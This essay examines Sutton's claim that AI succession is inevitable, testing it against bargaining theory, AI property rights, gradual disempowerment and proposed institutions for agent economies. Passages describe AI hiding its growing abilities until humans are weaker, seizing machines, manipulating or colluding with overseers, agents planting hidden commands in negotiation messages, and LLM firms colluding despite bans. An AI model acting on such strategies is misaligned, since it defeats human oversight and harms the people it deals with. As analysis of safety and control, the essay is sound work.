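In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton argues in four steps that this is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
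2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will pass to digital minds or to people who have augmented themselves with AI, though he accepts that this could turn out well or badly.

Sutton argues that because people don't agree, nobody should impose one set of goals on AI and nobody can prevent AI's rise. The second argument is weaker, because countries that disagree about much else have sometimes held back a technology for decades. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

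The fourth step is doubtful among people, since the smartest people seldom rule. For example, politicians decided where to drop the atomic bomb that physicists had designed. AI agents might have a larger advantage. For example, Sutton describes how an AI with spare computing power could send out copies of itself to learn new things and then absorb what they had learned. He expects this to be risky, because what the copies bring back could contain viruses or hidden goals that would take over the original AI. If so, a single agent would find it hard to grow without limit, which makes rule by one machine less likely, but a population of separate agents could still become more powerful than people.

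Succession does not strictly contradict Sutton's claim that human flourishing comes from cooperation. Pensioners, for example, can live well in a country that younger people run. But Sutton still needs to explain why the stronger agents would keep treating people well. His replies to Patel mostly address a different question, whether people are entitled to object.

One reply is that most people never had control. Sutton points out that they have no say over who commands nuclear weapons, and even citizens often cannot control their own states. Faggella's *Richard Sutton*, another podcast interview, is subtitled "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place". This is largely true of individuals, but the people who do have power still depend on followers, food and clean air, and AI agents might need none of these.

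Sutton also says that people's attitude to succession depends on how they feel about change. He says he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". Patel replies that the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar would still have been wise to ask what would replace him. When Sutton suggests that people could choose to see AIs as their offspring and be proud of them, Patel answers that the Nazis were human, and that kinship would not make anyone comfortable handing power to a generation of Nazis.

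Sutton then warns against the entitled idea that humans should always get their way because they were here first. He recommends working towards local goals, such as those of one's family, because people who try to dictate the future of the whole world will come into conflict. This is a good objection to people who want to control the world's future, but a poor one to people who want only to keep their homes and have enough to eat, since those local goals also depend on what the most powerful agents do.

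Patel suggests treating AI as a good parent treats a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse harmful requests but not planning its life. Sutton accepts much of this and adds that change should be voluntary, "rather than imposed on people". That requirement would protect people well if anyone could enforce it. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot meaningfully consent to something that will happen whatever they decide.

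Sutton has also discussed the possibility that cooperation fails. David Price asked him, for a Wall Street Journal essay quoted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that nothing is sacred about human DNA and that most species eventually go extinct. If humans really were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK". In *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Landymore objects that people with such views treat humanity as expendable while also giving it a special cosmic role as a stepping stone.

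Sutton's answer is conditional, and he does not say that he expects or wants extinction. His talks tend to run together the claims that succession would be good for the universe and that cooperation makes AI safe, but this answer separates them. Someone can believe the first claim without caring whether people do well out of succession, but an argument for the second has to show that they would.

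### Whether smarter beings exterminate less smart ones

At the Toronto session, Agüera y Arcas criticised the habit of equating intelligence with dominance, saying that smarter beings have virtually never exterminated less smart ones. According to Rifat, Sutton agreed and said he wanted to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

Taken literally, the claim is false. New Zealand had nine species of moa, large flightless birds, when Polynesian settlers arrived around 1300, and all nine were extinct within about two centuries. In a 2006 review, Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky reported that over roughly the past 50,000 years Australia lost about 88% of its genera of large mammals and South America about 83%. Africa, where large animals had evolved alongside humans, lost only about 18%. Researchers still dispute how much of the loss climate caused, but the moa died out when the climate was fairly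 stable.

The claim is closer to the truth if it covers only deliberate extermination, but it still has exceptions. From 1888 to 1909 the government of Tasmania paid a bounty for each dead thylacine, a striped marsupial predator that farmers blamed for killing sheep. The last known thylacine died in a Hobart zoo in 1936.

Whether killing is deliberate or careless makes little difference to the victims. An AI that needed land and energy could harm people without any hostility, much as the settlers harmed the moa. The history of our own genus is less clear. At least five other kinds of human were alive at some point in the past 300,000 years, including the Neanderthals, whom Sutton mentioned to Patel. All have disappeared, but nobody knows how far *Homo sapiens* was responsible or whether it was smarter than they were.

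Power matters more than intelligence. European colonists were no more intelligent than the peoples they killed and dispossessed, but they had better weapons and carried diseases to which those peoples had no immunity. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today because they are useful to people, but the chickens have no say in how they are treated.

Unlike animals, people can negotiate, which favours Sutton's argument. A moa could not offer a settler anything in return for its life, or threaten to make hunting difficult. How much negotiating helps people depends on what they have to bargain with.

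### When a stronger party trades and when it takes

The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard account of bargaining under the threat of force in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). He argues that because war is wasteful for both sides, some division of whatever they are fighting over would have left both better off, and he asks why they fail to agree on one.

Suppose that humans and an AI dispute a resource, such as a region's electricity supply, that is worth 1 to each of them. For simplicity, treat each side as a single agent. A fight need not involve weapons. The humans might try to switch the AI off and ban its successors, while the AI might sabotage power stations or seize the machines it runs on. Let p be the humans' chance of winning, h the cost of a fight to the humans and a its cost to the AI. On average,

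humans get p − h from fighting, and the AI gets 1 − p − a.

Both sides therefore prefer a settlement to a fight if it gives the humans a share between p − h and p + a.

| Humans' chance of winning | Cost to humans | Cost to the AI | Humans' share in a settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.02 |

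A peaceful settlement is available in every row, which supports Sutton's view that very different agents can avoid conflict. But its terms depend on the balance of power. In the last row, the humans would lose a fight and could hardly hurt the AI in the process. They therefore give up at least 98% of the resource even though the AI attacks nobody, which from their side is hard to tell apart from robbery.

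The stronger party uses force when bargaining breaks down, and Fearon identifies several reasons why it might. First, the sides may misjudge each other's strength. If the humans think they have an 80% chance of winning, they will insist on at least 0.7, and if the AI puts its own chance at 60%, it will insist on at least 0.5. These demands add up to 1.2, which is more than there is to share. Each side could correct the other's mistake by revealing its strength, but each has a reason to bluff, so neither can simply take the other's word. Second, the disputed thing may be impossible to divide, though one side can often compensate the other in some other way. The third reason matters most for AI: a settlement may depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep.

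### What stronger models get from weaker ones

Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how unequal agents divide gains when they can't use force. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents negotiated as buyers and sellers of real consumer products. Some models got markedly better prices for their side than others, so a customer's result depended partly on which model represented him. Agents also made mistakes that no sensible customer would accept, such as going over budget.

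An agent's bargaining power depends on its instructions as well as its ability. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warm agents did better overall, partly because they reached more deals. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming a large share of the value. Some entrants also used methods specific to machines, such as hiding commands in messages to get the other agent to reveal its position.

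In Anthropic's Project Deal, Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of the company's employees. In some versions of the market, the company's strongest model represented some employees and a smaller model represented others. Employees with the stronger model got better deals on average, but those with the smaller model did not seem to notice, and both groups rated their deals as about equally fair.

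This is a problem for Sutton's account, because punishment requires someone to notice a bad deal. Most of the losses in these experiments were small, but small losses can add up. If one person's agent earns two percentage points a year less on his savings than his neighbour's does, he will have about half as much as the neighbour after 35 years.

The experiments are also reassuring in one way. Weaker agents could refuse any offer and stronger ones could not seize anything, so even bad negotiators usually gained something. A property owner who negotiates badly under the protection of the law is much better off than the humans in the last row of the table. It is unclear whether that protection would last if the stronger party became more powerful than the authority that provides it.

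### The commitment problem

A commitment problem occurs when an agent cannot make a binding promise about how it will act later, when its interests or power have changed. It can lead to a fight even if both sides know each other's strength exactly and would prefer peace.

Suppose the resource is worth 1 in each of two periods, and the winner of a fight keeps it from then on. A fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. The humans have an 80% chance of winning in the first period but, because the AI is improving, only a 10% chance in the second.

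If the humans fight now, they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If they wait, the most they can get in the first period is the whole resource, worth 1. In the second period the AI could fight and expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it will accept no less than that, which leaves the humans with at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to them, so they do better by fighting.

| | Humans | AI | Total |
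|---|---|---|---|
| The humans fight now | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Peace, on the best terms the AI will later accept | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Peace, if the AI could bind itself to take only 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row to a fight. The AI might sincerely offer it, because it knows that the humans will otherwise attack. But when the second period comes, the AI will be able to get 0.8, and nothing will force it to accept 0.4. The humans can foresee this and reject the offer.

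Sutton attributes calls for control to fear. In this example, even calm humans who thought no ill of the AI would have reason to shut it down if they expected it to use its strength once it gained it, as people generally do. The AI wouldn't have to hate anyone either. An AI that understood its position would also have a reason to hide its growing abilities until the humans were less likely to win, which would make it harder for them to trust any AI that appeared weak.

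The result depends on the numbers. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, peace could be worth up to 1.6 to them and they would have no reason to fight. They would also keep the peace if a fight reduced each side's payoff by 0.3, or if their chance was already down to 60%. The danger arises when people are still strong, expect to weaken quickly and would lose little by fighting. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power cause this kind of breakdown, because slower ones leave room for a series of small concessions. NUS reports Sutton's suggestion that superintelligent agents are several decades away, which would leave more time to adjust than the few years that many AI companies expect.

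Humanity is also not a single agent. Sutton's first step, that no government speaks for everyone, is a reason to doubt that people would jointly attack a rising AI. Each country would prefer to leave the attack to others and would worry about losing the benefits of AI to a rival. A fight may therefore be less likely than the example suggests. But the same disunity would make it harder for people to insist on good terms while they still could, and in the example, if people don't fight, their share falls to 0.2 or less.

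The AI's promise could be believable if the AI had been built to value keeping its word, which would be a success for alignment. People could also make it believable by keeping the ability to switch the AI off, so that their chance of winning never fell to 10%, but that would be a form of control. Sutton rejects forced alignment and central control, so his proposal requires peace itself to be worth more to the AI than anything it could take.

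### Contract and property rights for AI

In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs whose goals conflict would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting means destroying or permanently disabling the other side. Protecting AIs from needless cruelty, as the law protects some animals, would hardly change this. They propose making peace more valuable by giving AIs the private-law rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them.

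These rights would allow a long series of small exchanges that each benefit both sides. An AI that can earn and keep money has a lawful way to pursue its goals, and it loses future income if it attacks its customers. People would lose the AI's services if they destroyed it. Salib and Goldstein base the case on human safety rather than AI welfare, so someone who thinks machines have no moral claims could still accept it. Sutton's belief that it would be wrong to keep powerful AIs as slaves supports a similar policy on moral grounds.

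The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much trade is needed. Suppose that peace also lets each side gain an amount g from trade in every period, and that a fight ends the trade for good. In the second period the AI would then settle for 0.8 − g of the resource, because it would keep its gains from trade as well. The most the humans can get from peace becomes

(1 + g) + (0.2 + g + g) = 1.2 + 3g

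which matches the 1.5 they expect from fighting when g is 0.1. A fairly modest gain from trade can therefore prevent the fight. But this assumes that the humans get the best terms the AI would accept. An AI that could dictate the terms in the second period, including the prices, would leave them with almost nothing. Trade would then have to be worth 0.5 to them in the first period alone.

The proposal should work best with AIs of roughly human ability that depend on people to run power stations and repair machines, because a war would destroy much of what they need. As AIs improve, people will have less to offer them, and comparative advantage does not guarantee that the gains from trade stay large. If an AI can foresee a time when trade with people will be worth almost nothing to it, that time poses the same problem as the last round of a repeated game.

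The evidence from international relations that trade prevents war is also mixed. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and the two countries were at war a year later. Trade had given both countries more to lose from fighting, but their governments had other reasons to fight.

Property rights might also make power shift faster. Suppose AIs own 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 20% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%. They would own half of everything after about 30 years, and 99% after another 30, without breaking any contracts. Fearon noted a similar problem with territory that gives its holder a military advantage, since conceding some of it makes the next demand harder to resist. A tax on AI-owned wealth could slow the process if the AIs still accepted the authority of the state that collected it.

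At first, when people were the stronger side, they would have a commitment problem of their own, because an AI has little reason to rely on a right that the next parliament can repeal. The economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast described in 1989 how England dealt with a similar problem. Its kings had often failed to repay their loans, so lenders were wary. The revolution of 1688 gave Parliament control over royal finances, and accepting this limit on its power let the Crown borrow far more than it otherwise could have. Government debt rose from about £1 million to almost £17 million in nine years.

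The English case also shows why a powerful AI's promise to humans is harder to secure. Lenders believed the Crown partly because Parliament had just removed a king and could do so again. Companies, which Salib and Goldstein take as their model, accept court judgments because the state can seize their assets and jail their directors. An AI stronger than any state would face no such threat. AI rights are therefore most useful for getting through the period when humans and AIs can still hurt each other, which may be the most dangerous one.

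### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could also lose their power without an AI ever threatening them. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people control them directly, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems could not function without human participation. AI could weaken the influence people have from being needed in all these systems at once, and their direct control may depend on that influence.

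Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because workers spend those wages. If AI did most of the work, more income would go to the owners of machines, and production would follow what those owners wanted, or what the AI systems buying for them wanted. Culture has always passed through human minds, which limited how much it could harm the people who held it. If AI systems wrote most books, songs and arguments, and people increasingly turned to AI companions for advice, stories and ideas could spread because they suited machines or held people's attention, regardless of their effect on people's lives.

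States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and most of its labour from AI systems would have less reason to listen to its citizens and more ability to ignore them. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a similar danger, but this one requires no plot, because each minister could just be choosing the cheapest way to run a department.

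Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the three systems affect one another. People who lose their income have less money to influence politics, and a government that no longer needs their taxes has less reason to protect their income. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying and for media that favour further automation. Fixing one system alone may therefore fail. The researchers think people's loss of influence could become permanent, and could end in human extinction if machines came to control the resources people depend on.

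The closest evidence comes from governments that live on oil. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to accompany less democratic government. One of his explanations is that a state with oil money can tax its people less and so owes them less in return. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a fund for its citizens. Institutions that are already strong may therefore survive when a government depends less on ordinary taxpayers. However, Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, soldiers and officials, so it has not faced the whole problem.

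Pensioners seem to be a counterexample too. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries are reluctant to cut their pensions. Their influence comes from their votes, their savings, and the support of younger people, who expect to grow old themselves and would not tolerate a government that robbed their parents. If nobody's work were needed, citizens would have only their votes and property to rely on, and would need a state that respected both.

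AI could also strengthen people's position. A citizen with a capable and loyal AI adviser could understand a tax bill or organise a campaign as well as a lobbyist can. This would work only if ordinary people had advisers about as good as those of companies and governments. The negotiation experiments suggest that people with weaker advisers might not notice what they were losing.

Sutton's answer to Patel, that change should be voluntary, offers little protection here, because every step could be voluntary. A customer chooses the cheaper service, a company automates to keep its customers, and voters welcome lower taxes. Together they give up the influence that let them refuse. As in Critch's production web, a single company or country that held back would mostly harm itself.

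Fearon's model suggests why people might not resist. If their bargaining power falls a little each year, no single year's loss is worth fighting over, although the total loss may be enormous. People have the best chance of securing something lasting, such as a share in the ownership of AI, while companies and governments still depend on their work. A promise to share the proceeds later would depend on the goodwill of whoever was in charge then.

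## Institutions proposed for societies of AI agents

Sutton asked his Shanghai audience to support institutionalized cooperation, but he has not described the institutions. Other researchers have proposed designs, which range from a few lines of code that let two programs trust each other to a legal and technical framework for whole markets of AI agents. Most of these designs exist only on paper or in simulation, and several need more central authority than Sutton suggests in his talks.

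### What agents need in order to cooperate

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed a field of research on helping people and machines improve their joint welfare. They name four elements of cooperation and illustrate them with self-driving cars:

- Understanding means knowing what others want, believe and can do. A car should be able to tell that a pedestrian looking at a phone has not noticed it.
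- Communication means sharing information in spite of mistrust or different languages. A car that spots debris on the road should be able to warn a car of another brand behind it.
- Commitment means making promises that others have reason to believe.
- Institutions are the norms and formal rules that support cooperation, from driving customs to legal systems. A city might charge drivers more to enter at busy times.

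Commitment is difficult even when the other elements are in place. In Conitzer's version of a parking example, a driver blocks the road while he waits for a space. If he stays put, he scores 3 and the driver behind him scores 0. If he moves aside and the second driver passes, they score 4 and 1. But once he has moved, the second driver can score 3 by taking the space, which leaves the first with 0. The first driver already knows this, so understanding the second driver better wouldn't help. He stays put, although both would be better off if the second driver could bind himself to pass.

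Dafoe and colleagues also warn that agents can use these abilities to exclude others, and that some of the abilities are closely related to coercion. An agent that can make a binding promise can usually make a binding threat. Conitzer illustrates this with a cartoon in which one self-driving car threatens to tailgate another until it moves over.

### Promises between programs that read each other

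The owner of a program can publish its code, whereas people can't show one another their intentions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz used published code to get cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two owners each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other before it moves. In Conitzer's version, the players score 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player scores 3 and the other scores 0.

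Suppose both owners submit this program:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The programs match, so both cooperate and score 2. If one owner switches to a program that always defects, the codes no longer match, so the other program defects too and he earns only 1. No other replacement can do better, because the other program defects against any program that differs from it. Neither owner has a reason to change, even though the players will never meet again and nobody keeps a record or punishes cheats.

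This version is fragile, since one extra space in the code would destroy cooperation. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program in 2018:

*With a small probability, cooperate. Otherwise, do what the other program does against this program.*

Suppose the small probability is 5%. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. Each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain with a decision to cooperate, so the chain lasts about 20 steps on average. Each simulation then copies that decision, back up to the start. A program that always defects meets cooperation only 5% of the time, so it averages 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, well below the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation. The program works much like tit for tat, except that it responds to a simulated move instead of a past one. It can therefore cooperate with any program that cooperates with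 it, whoever wrote the code.

Conitzer and Yuan Deng studied promises that players make in stages, as countries might disarm. Red publishes a first line that makes it cooperate with a probability of 40%, then waits for Blue to publish the same line before adding another. If Blue refuses, Red defects the other 60% of the time, and Blue can expect at most 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. Full cooperation is worth 2 to Blue, so Blue does better by continuing.

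All these methods require programs that others can read or simulate, and proof that the published code is the code that will run. Language models fail the first requirement, because nobody can predict a model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights, and simulating it would take an exact copy, including its memory and instructions, which its owner has good reasons to keep private. Sutton's agents would be even harder to simulate, because they would keep learning and a copy would soon be out of date.

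The idea suits small programs that handle one transaction, such as the escrow that lets Bob pay Alice for a gourd. People already use such programs, called "smart contracts", on blockchains, which are ledgers maintained jointly by many computers. Smart contracts pay out automatically when their conditions are met. They would work just as well for a cartel, because a seller who had used one to commit to a high price could not secretly undercut the others.

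### Auctions and missions

The most detailed economic proposals are in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They expect AI agents to trade with one another and with people in one vast market that nobody planned. They would prefer a "sandbox economy", a set of digital markets for agents with controlled links to the human economy. Agents might use their own currency, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a sudden crash in their markets would do less damage to the human economy.

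The barrier is proposed as a remedy for coordination failure, but building it requires many people to coordinate first. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls how open the agent economy is to the human one. A firm that kept its agents inside the sandbox could lose business to a firm that did not.

One proposal is to use auctions inside the sandbox to reduce unequal power. It draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people dividing resources fairly by bidding with equal amounts of money. Suppose Ana and Ben each receive 100 credits, and their agents bid for a block of computing time and a data set. Ana values the computing time at 80 credits and the data at 20, while Ben values them at 30 and 70. If each item goes to the higher bidder at the other's bid, Ana gets the computing time for 30 credits and Ben gets the data for 20. Counting unspent credits, each values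 their own result at 150 and the other's at 100. Neither would swap, so the division passes what Dworkin called the envy test.

Giving agents equal budgets does not make them equally good at bidding. If Ben's agent mistakenly paid 75 credits for the data, Ben would value his own result at 95 and Ana's at 100, so he would prefer hers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also concede that the auction leaves out anyone without an agent.

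The auction also needs an authority to issue the credits and decide what is for sale. The owner of a data centre has little reason to accept credits that buy nothing outside the sandbox, so a government or the members of a community would have to supply the resources. Researchers have so far tried such auctions only in small proofs of concept.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "mission economies", which would reward agents for progress towards a public goal, such as reducing plastic pollution. This addresses coordination failures in which everybody wants a result but nobody gains by paying for it alone. It requires a legitimate way to choose the mission and a measure of progress that agents can't cheat. Mission-oriented policies that governments have tried without AI agents have yet to produce results in many areas. Critics say that such policies ignore disagreement about goals, rely too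 much on direction from above, favour particular industries, and have harmful side effects. A mission also gives agents a common purpose, whereas Sutton presented decentralized cooperation as a sturdier alternative to common purpose.

*Virtual Agent Economies* includes a result that supports decentralization. In a 2025 study of traffic control, a planner who directed most of the vehicles could not find a strategy that both served each driver's interests and withstood competition from other planners. Only decentralized competition achieved the greatest overall benefit. This is a single theoretical case, and traffic still needs someone to build roads and set rules.

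### Identity, reputation and liability

Punishing a cheat depends on recognising it, and agents can easily copy themselves or change names. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes giving agents decentralized identifiers, which are unique names tied to secret digital keys. An agent proves who it is by signing messages with its key, and no central office has to approve the name. The simplest kind of identifier costs almost nothing to create and is meant for temporary agents, but an agent can easily escape a bad reputation by creating a new one.

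*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, takes a different approach. It proposes that every agent, including any created by another agent, must register in a central directory under the verified legal identity of its owner. An agent that cheats then can't get a fresh start by copying itself or changing its name. However, the office that runs the directory could shut an agent out of the market by refusing to register it.

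An agent must also be able to take its good record with it. A marketplace could sign a digital credential stating that a seller has completed 500 sales. The seller's agent would keep the credential and show it to new buyers, who could check the signature and decide whether to trust the marketplace. But a seller can choose which credentials to show, so buyers also need a list of complaints or cancelled credentials that the seller doesn't control.

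Privacy can conflict with reputation too. An agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its budget. *Virtual Agent Economies* also recommends making such proofs impossible to link, so that nobody can track an agent from one deal to the next. If a dishonest agent used unlinkable proofs everywhere, its victims would be unable to tell whether they had met it before.

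Some schemes, such as equal auction credits, require checking that each account belongs to a different person. One method infers this from a network of people who vouch for one another. Another, Worldcoin, scans people's irises and stores a code derived from the scan. Both exist, but Kenya in 2023 and Spain in 2024 ordered Worldcoin to stop scanning because of concerns about personal data.

A bond can deter an agent that has no reputation to lose. The agent deposits money before it accepts a job and forfeits it if it cheats. If p is the chance of getting caught, the bond deters cheating when

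p × bond ≥ gain from cheating

Agents could be required to post a bond, which they forfeit if caught cheating. To deter an agent that could gain $10,000 by cheating and has a 25% chance of getting caught, the bond must be at least $40,000. Unlike reputation, a bond still deters cheating in the last round, provided that somebody holds the money until victims have had time to complain. Builders have long posted bonds of this kind. But a $40,000 bond would keep many honest newcomers out, and somebody has to judge whether the agent cheated. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives that job to an independent AI overseer, which might itself collude.

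Legal liability makes owners pay for the harm their agents do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents cause harm together. The fault might lie in a model, its tools, the data, a user's request or another agent's attack, or the harm might come only from how the agents interacted.

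Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, like a company. Victims could then claim compensation without finding out which agent was to blame. This works only if the group has money to pay them. A company has assets and directors, but a loose group of agents with different owners may have neither. Agents with property rights of the kind that Salib and Goldstein propose could pay victims themselves, but liability could not deter them from causing harm much larger than their wealth.

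### Defence in four layers

*Distributional AGI Safety* is mainly about a danger that inspecting individual agents would miss. Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence may first appear across a network of narrower agents, and that people may not notice when it happens. For example, if one agent can search for company reports, another can extract the figures, and a third can analyse them, an agent that coordinates the three can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone.

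They propose four layers of defence: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. The table lists some of the measures and the closest equivalents people already use.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | What it requires | Existing equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halts when activity surges | Crashes too fast for people to stop | A marketplace that can pause its users | Trading halts on stock exchanges |
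| Taxes on harmful activity | Costs that prices leave out | Somebody to measure the harm and collect the tax | Pollution taxes |
| Compulsory insurance | Harm that an owner can't afford to pay for | Insurers who can estimate the risk | Car insurance |
| Limits on how much power or computing one group holds | A group strong enough to ignore the rules | Knowledge of who controls what | Competition law |

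A tax could, for example, discourage agents from filling a shared database with near-duplicates, which make searches slower and less accurate for everybody else. The database could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low fee for one that adds something new. Even here, somebody has to decide what counts as useful, since duplicates are sometimes valuable.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. They suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. These could stop agents from competing by being less careful, as long as customers value their own safety, but would help much less where the danger falls on bystanders.

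The layers work best if they fail independently. If each of the four stops 90% of attacks, one attack in 10,000 gets through. But if the same AI model runs all four and the same trick fools it every time, one in ten gets through. People are meant to approve important actions as a further check, but agents may act too often for anyone to keep up, or learn to manipulate their overseers. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore proposes that automated systems handle routine cases and temporarily freeze suspicious accounts, leaving only the hardest cases to people.

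Much of this framework conflicts with Sutton's position. The framework's first layer includes limits on agents whose abilities rise too quickly, and its second requires every agent to be aligned and to have a reliable off switch. Tomašev and colleagues expect markets to help align groups of agents, but not to replace the alignment of individual agents. They also acknowledge that many of their measures still need to be developed in practice.

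### One enforcer

All these rules need someone to enforce them. The simplest enforcer is a single authority, and there is some experimental evidence about what one can do. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, had two AI agents run competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as output rose. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm specialising in one product.

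The researchers compared three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each. Some firms had no rule against collusion, and some had instructions that forbade it. The others faced a program that checked production figures and market shares after every round. It began with a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of the offender's profit for the round, and could suspend a firm. Firms could also earn credits for improving.

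| | No rule | Written ban only | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Penalties reduced collusion for all three models tested and for all three pairings of different models. This supports Sutton's view that agents can behave well because it benefits them, whatever their goals. As with bonds, the study requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the gain from colluding.

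The agents did not always obey the rules, however. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The study also measured collusion partly by the same signs of specialisation and market concentration that the program penalised, so firms may have learned to avoid those signs while competing less than the figures suggest. Profits fell by 16%, probably in part because of the fines. The market had only two firms, and neither could hide its output, leave or attack the enforcer.

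This enforcer has great power over the firms, but it can act only on rules published in advance, and it records every action. It doesn't set the firms' goals. These limits make it close to the kind of authority Sutton seems to accept. But someone still has to write the rules, and in this experiment the researchers chose the thresholds after trial runs.

Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any threshold they know about, so they want to keep some of the triggers for intervention secret. But an innocent agent would find a secret trigger harder to challenge, which makes it easier for the enforcer to abuse its power. They accept that their framework needs some central enforcement, and that people or the agents themselves might take control of it and use it against others.

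### Several enforcers

Dividing enforcement among several authorities makes capture harder. Suppose an enforcer misses 20% of cheats, and there is a 5% chance that a rival can bribe it to punish an innocent agent. The table compares one such enforcer with three that fail independently.

| Arrangement | A cheat escapes | A bribed punishment succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One enforcer | 20% | 5% |
| Three, any of which can punish | 0.8% | 14.3% |
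| Three, two of which must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Letting any one of three enforcers punish alone catches nearly every cheat but gives a briber three chances. Requiring two of the three to agree catches more cheats than a single enforcer would and is harder to corrupt through bribery. This advantage shrinks if all three rely on the same AI model to judge cases, or if an agent does its damage before two of them can agree.

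*Distributional AGI Safety* includes a regulatory market, an idea from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets safety goals and licenses private auditors and insurers, who compete to check that companies meet the goals. The government keeps authority over the goals and licences but not over the methods. The weakness is that companies may choose the most lenient auditor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for the business of the banks whose securities they rated, and gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

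*Gaming the Future*, the Foresight Institute's book, relies much less on regulators. Its central rule is that no player may force another into an arrangement. Players have a reason to defend the rule even when breaking it would benefit them, because a weaker rule would also let others cheat them. The book compares this to the American constitution, which no faction finds ideal but which survives because each fears what a replacement might contain.

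The book also recommends making each decision at the smallest scale that can handle it, and having the other players join forces against any that grows too strong. Its historical model is the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648. Outside powers promised to defend the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire, and an injured party could call on them for help. The book names Spain and France as the guarantors, but they were France and Sweden.

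The settlement lasted a long time, but it also shows the risk of strong guarantors. In 1681 France seized Strasbourg, a city of the empire whose constitution it had promised to defend. Several enforcers can restrain one another only while none is stronger than the rest combined and the others are willing to make the sacrifices that acting requires. An AI that grew quickly could become stronger than all the others combined before they had agreed to act.

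### Enforcement by the agents themselves

*Gaming the Future* presents natural language as its ideal of order without a ruler. Nobody has the authority to fix what words mean, yet people understand one another. Language is an easy case, however, because speakers usually gain nothing by using words in a private sense. Since a seller often gains by breaking a promise, somebody has to take on the burden of punishing him.

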